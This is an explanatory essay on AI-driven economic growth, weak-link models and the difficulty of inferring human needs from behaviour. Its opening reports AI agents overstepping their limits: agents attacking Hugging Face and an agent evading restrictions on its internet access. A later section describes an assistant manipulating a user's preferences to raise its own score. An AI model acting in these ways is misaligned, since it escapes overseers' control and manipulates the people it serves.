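Chalmers thought in 2010 that the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was people choosing not to continue. In 2026 developers chose to stop several times, though only briefly. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

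OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and tool use for its most capable models in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Reuters reported that the company had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra.

In September, while METR was still examining Anthropic's data, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump opposed it. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and METR still found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast in October as a year earlier. A longer pause would flatten the capability curves even without diminishing returns.

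## Whether faster AI progress would transform the economy as fast

AI research at Anthropic may have doubled its pace within a year, but the wider economy has not sped up similarly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent a year for 150 years. The economy takes about 35 years to double at that rate, but would take less than four at 20 per cent, the rate that the economist William Nordhaus treats as an economic singularity.

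### Methods, products and adoption

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), make the best-known case for a slow transformation in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread through the economy as other normal technologies, such as electricity and the internet, did, and that people should not think of it as a separate species. They do not mean that AI is unimportant.

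Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three activities. Researchers invent methods, such as language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as an editor that writes code, an example from Narayanan's slides. People and organisations then adopt the products and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

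Self-improving AI would directly speed up only the development of new models. Suppose a new model reads X-rays better than any radiologist. A company still has to connect it to hospital records and get a regulator's approval, and the hospital has to settle who is liable for mistakes. If the model arrives two years earlier, this process starts earlier but doesn't necessarily get shorter. The history of electricity gives this view some support. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

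In May 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had revived claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. In July, they asked in another essay whether AI could even slow science. Kapoor was still presenting the thesis in January 2026 (Authors Alliance, *Future Knowledge live recording*, 2026). Coding agents were already available when the original essay came out, but AI companies now use them for much more of their programming.

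Those agents weaken the comparison with electricity somewhat. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, whereas AI can help build products and can sometimes use the software a company already has. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues more generally that early impacts may well be gradual, but that this doesn't mean AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. Regulation and liability are harder to get around, though, because they depend on what people will accept.

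### Weak links

Economists have a related argument that does not depend on slow adoption. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work a hundredfold. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 days don't change. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it goes about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine could save only the remaining 0.9 of a day. Extending AI to more of the work helps far more:

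| Share of the work sped up a hundredfold | Days the project takes | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 times |
| 99% | 1.99 | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 | 100 times |

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. The tasks people still do may hold back growth, but growth can become explosive if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

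How much the remaining tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between tasks instead of between researchers and compute. With two tasks, the formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, becomes:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). When both amounts are 2, output is 1. Raising the first a hundredfold, to 200, raises output only to 1.98, and even an infinite amount would raise it only to 2. If σ were 2, the same hundredfold increase would raise output about thirtyfold.

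Jones uses computers as an example of a weak-link economy. People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth may well accelerate, but that the large gains won't come until machines can do the vast majority of these remaining tasks. He adds that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because someone trying to do harm needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

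Jones and Tonetti tested the weak-link argument on American data. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines and workers improving at their actual rates. Productivity means output for a given amount of labour and capital. Most of the growth therefore came from giving machines new tasks, as the argument implies. The figure is uncertain because they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement".

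Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. This happens only when machines take over the last human tasks. They warn that these numbers may still change.

In the fast scenario, annual economic growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). That rate would double the economy in under six years, though it is slow by the standards of the singularity debate. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come earlier. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

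Economists disagree about the next decade too. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth and Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points, both far short of explosive growth.

The weak-link argument is convincing for an economy that AI automates in part, but it doesn't show that any task will stay human. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) illustrates this with airline pilots. Going from two pilots per plane to one doubles the number of flights per pilot, but once planes need no pilots, the number of flights no longer depends on how many pilots there are.

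### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic data. In his theory, the outcome depends on how well information can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and raw materials, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution (σ). If σ is above 1, the economy shifts towards fast-improving computers and software, which then help to produce more computers and software. If σ is below 1, the slow-improving inputs increasingly limit growth, and better computers eventually make little difference.

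He simulated an economy with a constant workforce, a σ of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year. Growth looks ordinary for about 70 years and then shoots up. Wages also soar, although workers receive a shrinking share of income. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that growth accelerates in this model without any change in the rate of innovation.

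From the theory, Nordhaus derived six tests of what businesses produce and how they produce it, and applied them to American data up to about 2015:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between labour and capital is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
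| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Rising, though the share of computers had fallen recently | Positive |
| Poor measurement is hiding a productivity boom | No broad speed-up in industries that use the technology | Negative |

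Only two of the six tests pointed towards acceleration, both weakly. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology had even further to go, with software at 1.6 per cent of private capital in 2012 and computers at 0.5 per cent (Nordhaus 2015, the first version of the paper). A separate test of consumer spending found no sign of acceleration.

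The four tests that failed show that a singularity had not begun by 2015, though few people claimed it had. The two that passed are a poor guide to its date, because extending them in a straight line assumes that AI will not change the trend. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive. His tests are more useful for detecting a singularity than for forecasting one, but they could detect it late, because his simulation shows little change until the shift to information capital is well advanced.

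Growth has not accelerated, which is more awkward for Kurzweil because he had expected it to be rising by now. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that in recent years American growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

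Even an intelligence explosion might have little effect on most of the economy, at least at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the broad ones the rest of the economy uses. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so they could accelerate even if the broad ones did not.

AI could improve faster than it transforms the economy because some work, such as speeding up programs and much of mathematics, is easier to check than the rest. It may take years to see whether a new management structure works, and by then many other things will have changed.

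Cunningham and colleagues add two numbers to determine whether AI's broad capabilities accelerate. The first is the strength of the feedback in AI research, which is the percentage by which improvements speed up when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If this is above 1, algorithmic progress accelerates. The second is the percentage change, for the same gain in efficiency, in how strongly broad capabilities respond to better algorithms. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the sum is above 1. For example, if the feedback is 1.2 but each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens that response by 0.3 per cent, the sum is 0.9, so broad progress slows down while AI research accelerates.

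Nobody has measured these numbers outside AI research. Success in narrow work could also spread to other fields. A system that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues still think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also accept that even AI with superhuman abilities across the board might not greatly accelerate other technologies, because people would still have to run experiments, build supply chains for special materials and comply with regulations. A superintelligence might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but measuring its effect on five-year survival would still take five years.

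### What firms report so far

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, reaching half of all firms would take almost five more years. This measure counts a firm that uses a chatbot for its emails the same as one that has reorganised itself around AI, so it gives little idea of the economic effect.

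Software provides better evidence, because AI is already very good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. This roughly fits the weak-link argument. If coding made up about 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. The rest of the work would be deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to use it. However, coding activity is not the same as coding speed, and some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

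The effect on whole companies is smaller still. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*. As Cunningham and colleagues report, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. The productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year, and because it exceeds the gain in output, it implies slightly fewer jobs.

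Executives may not notice small gains, and they have no special ability to foresee what AI will do in three years. Official output figures also miss some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would want to give up chatbots. The answers imply that chatbots are worth considerably more to users than AI companies earn from them.

These figures fit the view that AI is a normal technology, but they fit the main rival view, that AI will make growth explode, nearly as well. If growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks, it will look ordinary for most of the period before that. The figures do count against the expectation that AI's success on benchmarks would show up in output right away.

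### Past jumps in the growth rate

The 150 years of steady growth that Jones describes are a small part of economic history. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson looked at all of that history and found two large jumps in the growth rate. Among hunter-gatherers, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years, and the economy grew at roughly the same rate. After farming spread, the economy doubled about every 900 years, and since the Industrial Revolution it has doubled about every 15 years.

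Each jump therefore multiplied the growth rate by about 60 to 280. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months. Someone in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous thousand years would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution.

Hanson thought intelligent machines were the most likely cause of another jump. In today's economy, factories can quickly make more machines but not more workers. If machines could do everything workers do, factories could also make the workforce, and the economy could grow as fast as it could copy its equipment.

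Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and the figures for prehistory are rough guesses. The pattern doesn't explain why a third jump would happen or be as large as the others, but it does show that a long period of steady growth is weak evidence that growth will stay steady. Similarly, Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* finds no good economic reason to rule out explosive growth this century, and a plausible economic case that sufficiently advanced AI would cause it.

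### Feedback through chips and money

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, presents the best current model of how such a jump could happen. Most estimates of the feedback in AI research hold the number of chips constant. This model includes the ways software, hardware and the wider economy improve one another, so feedback loops that are too weak on their own can together be strong enough to produce explosive growth.

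Suppose that 1 per cent better software speeds up software improvements by 0.6 per cent and hardware improvements by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent better hardware speeds up hardware improvements by 0.6 per cent and software improvements by 0.5 per cent. Progress in either one alone would slow down, because 0.6 is less than 1. But when both get 1 per cent better, improvements in each speed up by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent. The improvements now grow faster than the technology itself, so progress accelerates. With more than two technologies, progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures how strongly the whole network reinforces itself, is above 1.

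The economy adds further feedback loops. More capable AI raises output, some of the extra output pays for chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Chan and colleagues conclude from the model that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This is a serious answer to the weak-link argument, because AI can keep taking over tasks while the remaining ones slow progress. But "fast enough" is a demanding condition, and nobody knows which tasks will resist automation or for how long.

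These loops are slower than the software loop because they depend on construction, which neighbours can object to. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

The financial loop can start without any visible change in national output, because an AI company can spend its own rising revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. They estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, although investors still pay for much of the spending. Revenue that started at 1 per cent of national output and tripled every year would exceed national output in a little over four years. Well before then, either AI would have to raise growth across the economy, or spending on chips would have to grow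 more slowly.

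## Whether human needs can be inferred from behaviour

Growth in AI and the economy, however fast, would not show that machines know what people need. The argument that a superintelligence would understand people's needs better than any doctor or friend assumes that those needs can be inferred from what people say and do. If they can't, more intelligence and more data won't be enough.

### Working back from choices to goals

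Researchers often train a machine by giving it a goal and letting it learn how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead observes how someone acts and infers their goal, expressed as a reward function that scores every action in every situation. Copying the person would be simpler, but the machine would also copy their mistakes. If it instead infers where a poor driver is trying to go, it might find a better route.

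To work back from choices to goals, the machine has to assume something about how well people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality. People usually pick the better option but make random mistakes, so the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to:

exp(β × U(c))

Here U(c) is the value the person can expect from the option, and β measures how reliably they choose. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β increases, they choose the best option more consistently. Developers use the same kind of formula to train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

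Suppose a man can have cake or fruit after lunch and takes cake on 88 days out of 100. The formula fits this record whenever β multiplied by the difference in value between cake and fruit equals 2:

| β | Value of cake minus value of fruit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | He likes cake a little more and chooses carefully |
| 0.5 | 4 | He likes cake much more and chooses carelessly |
| −2 | −1 | He prefers fruit and tends to choose what he likes less |

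Under the first two interpretations, he prefers cake, so the difference between them hardly matters to someone deciding what to serve him. The third reverses his preference, and the usual method rules it out only because researchers assume that β is positive.

Random mistakes cancel out over many observations, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. If a man resolves every morning to eat fruit but eats cake every lunchtime, a machine that treats all mistakes as random will wrongly infer that he wants cake, and more observations will increase its confidence.

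### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that a machine cannot learn people's biases along with their goals without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the full argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat behaviour as the product of a hidden goal and a hidden "planner" that turns the goal into actions. The planner contains all the person's rationality, bias and habit.

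Suppose the man now eats cake every day. At least three pairs of goal and planner fit:

| Goal | Planner | What a helpful machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| To eat cake | Picks whatever serves the goal best | Bring him cake |
| To avoid cake | Picks whatever serves the goal worst | Keep cake away from him |
| None | Repeats a habit, whatever the goal | Nothing in particular |

Observing a person in more situations doesn't show whether he pursues his goals or perversely acts against them. If he crosses town in the rain to buy cake, he may like cake, or he may hate cake, rain and spending money and be acting against all three preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. It can then predict him perfectly, but any goal still fits his behaviour, because there is always some planner,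 or way of turning goals into actions, that would produce the same behaviour from that goal.

A machine in this position can't safely hedge either. If it brings cake on half the days and fruit on the others, it will give him the wrong thing half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the machine does, there is a possible goal for which it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst mistake.

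When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any pair of goal and planner that fits the man must reproduce his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation consists of that shortest program plus a few symbols stating that he has no goal, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The other two explanations in the table are about as simple.

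Most people would give a richer explanation, that he enjoys cake but also wants to stay healthy, and gives too little weight to next year. To state this exactly, a program must specify how large each bias is and which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A program that predicts what they pay needs only the prices, but one that describes their preferences must also label the effect of the digits as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the sensible explanation is longer than the three crude ones, so Occam's razor will rule it out.

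They offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The man's brain produces his behaviour, and if it contains something like goals and biases, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain them too. They also point out that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success. But physicists haven't found all the laws of nature either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

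Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Behaviour that can be explained as pursuing a goal can also be explained as pursuing the opposite goal and always choosing badly. A program that looks for the lowest score is as short as one that looks for the highest. People reject the second explanation because they think it absurd that anyone would live like that, but a machine would need to be given this assumption about human beings.

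Observing a person's reasoning would reveal more about what they want than observing their behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and has to decide whether to match Bob's bet. She might match it because she thinks her cards will probably win and she wants the money. Or she might be attracted to Bob, judge from his confidence that he has the better hand, and match it to flatter him by letting him win. Her move is the same in both cases, but someone who could read her reasoning could tell which motive she had. Kurzweil's brain-connected machines would have this advantage. But brain activity isn't labelled, so they would still have to work out which activity represents Alice's beliefs about who will win and which represents what she wants.

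### Shared assumptions, text and questions

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. A shopkeeper doesn't seriously wonder whether her regular customers hate everything they buy. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they include beliefs about what counts as a sensible choice. Anyone who raises people's everyday success as an objection therefore accepts their main point, though that success also shows that the problem can be solved in practice.

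Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. The assumption makes the perverse cake-eater implausible, because he would have to work out the best option every day and then avoid it. It also gives more weight to choices made after long thought. If the man orders fruit whenever he plans his meals a week ahead, that is evidence that he doesn't really want cake. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to carry out. The assumption also involves the value judgement that a person's considered choices represent them better than their impulsive ones.

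Irrational behaviour can even help a machine infer people's goals, provided the machine has the right model of the irrationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that short-sighted people with different goals can behave more differently from one another than good planners would, which makes their goals easier to tell apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates how far real behaviour can depart from the usual models before the inferences go wrong, and describes the relationship between preferences and behaviour as too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

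Machines might instead learn people's assumptions from text. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Nothing in a standard preference model makes small classes a better explanation for the choice than alphabetical order. A language model that has to explain the choice in words will mention the classes, because it was trained on many explanations written by people.

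Wojtowicz and colleagues used this ability in two experiments, one with 450 people on moral dilemmas and one with 449 people on films. A language model listed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten factors, such as privacy or emotional depth. A preference model limited to these factors predicted people's further choices better than one limited to random combinations of features.

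Text contains people's assumptions about one another, including the wrong ones. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' predictions with a large set of real human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people actually made, as people also do when predicting one another. Training a model to be helpful may add another bias. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that such training made models worse at predicting people's behaviour in repeated bargaining and similar games, but better in simple one-round games.

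The machine can also ask people about their needs, and a single question to the cake-eater might reveal more than a year of observation. After each choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what the model had inferred about them and let them correct it, which improved its predictions further.

But answers are also behaviour, so a machine has to assume that people usually know what they want and tell the truth. This assumption is sensible but has known exceptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. The machine then has to decide which answer to believe. The thirsty man with undiagnosed diabetes poses a different problem, because he could answer every question honestly and never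 mention the treatment he needs.

### From preferences to needs

Philosophers disagree about what a need is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the British philosopher David Wiggins distinguishes instrumental needs from categorical ones. An instrumental need depends on a person's goal, as when an arsonist needs a match because he wants to start a fire. A categorical need is something a person must have to avoid harm, whatever they want. The needs that matter most morally are those he calls vital, where going without would cause serious harm, the need is hard to change, and hardly anything else would do instead.

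Needs are in one way easier to discover than preferences. A doctor can establish that a man needs treatment for diabetes without knowing what he enjoys or how rationally he chooses, so the puzzle about planners and goals doesn't arise. Len Doyal and Ian Gough list physical health and the mental ability to make choices as the two basic human needs, and connect them to things social scientists can measure, such as clean water, safe housing and security in childhood. A machine with good medical and social data could use such a list to detect needs that people have not noticed themselves.

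The difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. The political philosopher David Miller thinks people are harmed if they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society. Being unable to read is then a harm in a technologically advanced country, but might not be one in a society without writing. To apply this definition, a machine would have to know what a decent life requires, and people in the same society may disagree about that.

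According to the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, cravings can count as needs because people who cannot rid themselves of a desire, as in addiction, are harmed when they can't satisfy it. If the cake-eater's habit has become such a craving, and the cake is also damaging his health, he will suffer some harm whether he gets the cake or not. Doctors can estimate both harms, but they have no unit for comparing a year of misery with a year of life.

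Brian Barry, another political philosopher, objected that needs have no importance of their own, because people always need something for the sake of some end, and the only interesting questions are about the ends. Wiggins replied that avoiding harm is part of what "need" means and requires no further justification. For someone building a machine, the dispute matters less than it seems, because either way somebody has to specify what the machine should count as a worthwhile end or a harm.

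Even a correct list of needs might not determine what the machine should do. James Griffin imagined scholars who can have either a larger library or exercise equipment. They need the equipment for their health and only want the library, yet it seems odd to insist that they take the equipment. Doyal warns in *Thinking about Human Need* that self-proclaimed authorities have long used claims about other people's needs to justify their power over them. A company whose machine supposedly identified people's needs better than they could themselves would be well placed to do the same. Defenders of the concept of need answer that the people affected can help decide what they need. This is a good safeguard against abuse, but having to consult people first gives up some of the foresight that Kurzweil promised.

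### Preferences that are unformed or that change

Sometimes a person has no existing preference to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choice. They give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. A machine might correctly predict that they will emigrate, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had wanted security more than freedom all along.

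Reasons also determine how a preference carries over to new situations. The man may be just as happy with ice cream if he eats cake because he likes sugar, but not if he eats it because his late wife used to bake it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want machines to model how people apply ideas such as health, beauty or honesty, weigh them against one another, and then decide. They think language models may have learned roughly what such ideas mean, but would not on their own be good models of people.

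A helpful machine can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for altering them. For example, a social media feed might make someone want angry posts and then supply them efficiently.

Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen even if the machine is trying to do what the person wants. Suppose an assistant can help a man as he is, which will satisfy his wants to a level of 6 out of 10. It could instead persuade him to want something that is very easy to supply. Judged by his old wants, he would then be at 5.6, and judged by the new ones, at 10. The assistant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that his old wants are the ones that count. The expected score if it persuades him is:

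0.9 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.04

This is slightly more than 6, so the assistant persuades him, although it predicts that this will probably make him worse off. Greater intelligence would make the assistant more persuasive and better at finding wants that are easy to satisfy, but would not enable it to determine which wants count.

Good teachers and doctors change what people want, so an assistant that avoided the problem by never influencing anyone would be of little use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight ways to define an AI system's goal when preferences can change. All of them either allow undesirable influence or make the system too cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that user satisfaction is no evidence of whether a system respects people's choices or shapes their wants, because either kind of system can leave people with what they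 say they want.

### When people's needs conflict

Most decisions affect more than one person, so even a machine that understood everyone perfectly would have to choose between their interests. The simplest method is to add up preferences. Suppose a thousand residents would each gain 1 point of satisfaction if their street were closed to traffic, while one resident would lose 500 points because an ambulance could no longer reach her in time. The total favours closing the street, by 1,000 points to 500. Metapsychology's *The Philosophy of Need* reports that Wiggins objects to this kind of result, in which the preferences of many people outweigh the vital needs of a few.

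If needs took priority, medical needs alone could absorb any budget, and someone would still have to choose between two patients who need the same machine. Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate people's wishes would not settle that choice if the extrapolated wishes also conflicted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, as people expect of a nurse or a lawyer, rather than try to infer what people need. They think everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A medical assistant might have to tell patients about a likely illness but leave the choice of treatment to them. It could do this well without a complete theory of what is good for anyone. However, the people with the most power may get the standards they want from the negotiation.

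### What more capability would solve

The cake-eater's case contains both kinds of problem:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Will he eat cake tomorrow? | More data about him |
| Is the cake damaging his health? | Medical tests and knowledge |
| Would he choose differently after a week's thought? | Asking him, or a trial |
| Does his considered choice count for more than his daily one? | A value judgement |
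| Is a shorter life with cake worse for him than a longer one without? | A value judgement, probably his own |
| May a machine change his tastes for his own good? | A value judgement |

More capable machines should get much better at the first three. They could also inform the value judgements, for example by telling him how many years the cake is likely to take off his life. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that records of behaviour and a preference for simple theories are not enough to discover what is truly good for people. It does not prove that a superintelligence could never discover this.

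Many of the value judgements are uncontroversial. Hardly anyone denies that untreated diabetes is harmful, so a machine with ordinary human assumptions and good medical data could foresee the thirsty man's need without settling any philosophical dispute. The climber who keeps risking his life is a harder case, because people disagree about the value judgement it requires.

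## How well AI systems predict what people want and need

Behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goals, but machines trained on human text have already learned many ordinary assumptions about people. Researchers have tested how much these assumptions help by having AI systems predict people's answers, choices and life outcomes. They have also tested whether assistants can work out what someone needs before being told.

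### Predicting answers and choices

The best-known early result is from *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015), in which Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell predicted the personality scores of 86,220 volunteers from the Facebook pages they had liked. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers to a long questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for the judgements of friends and relatives. The model needed only 10 likes to be more accurate than a colleague, but about 300 to match a spouse. The comparison slightly favoured the model, because the researchers had fitted it to this questionnaire and gave the friends a much shorter one. Predicting personality is also very different from predicting needs, since a shopkeeper who knows that a customer is conscientious still does not know what he wants to drink.

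For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues collected much richer data. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also completed surveys, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 what one person had said and asked it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person would. They withheld the person's own answer to each question.

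| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Someone who knew nothing about a participant could predict 59.3 per cent of their answers correctly, and participants repeated their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time. With the interview and surveys together, Claude's accuracy was two-thirds of the way from the first figure to the second. With demographic facts, it was barely above 59.3 per cent.

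Some of this was retrieval, because the interviews stated the answers to about one in ten questions. For about four in ten, they gave the model something to reason from; a participant who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably has no supervisor at work. The model captured individuals to some extent, as its answers matched the person it was imitating 73 per cent of the time and a simulation of nobody in particular 64 per cent. When it had only demographic facts, its answers matched that simulation more often than they matched the person.

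The simulations did much worse at predicting how people played games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The simulations chose more like someone trying to maximise their earnings than the real players did, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that language models predict more rational behaviour than people show. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. An assistant that relied on what its user says about himself would have the same difficulty.

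A model can also learn to predict people's choices from records of past choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The trained model predicted the choices of participants left out of the training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly every experiment. It typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the option a person chose, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

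*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the claim that this success makes Centaur a candidate for a theory of the human mind. That objection matters little if the aim is only to predict what people will do. A bigger limitation is that Centaur is given a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment before it predicts the next one. Someone choosing between two slot machines may provide dozens of examples of almost the same decision, but people choose a career or a doctor only a few times in their lives.

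### Why groups are easier to predict than individuals

AI systems can predict the opinions of groups quite accurately. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model small enough to run on a laptop that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9 per cent, and a statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8 per cent.

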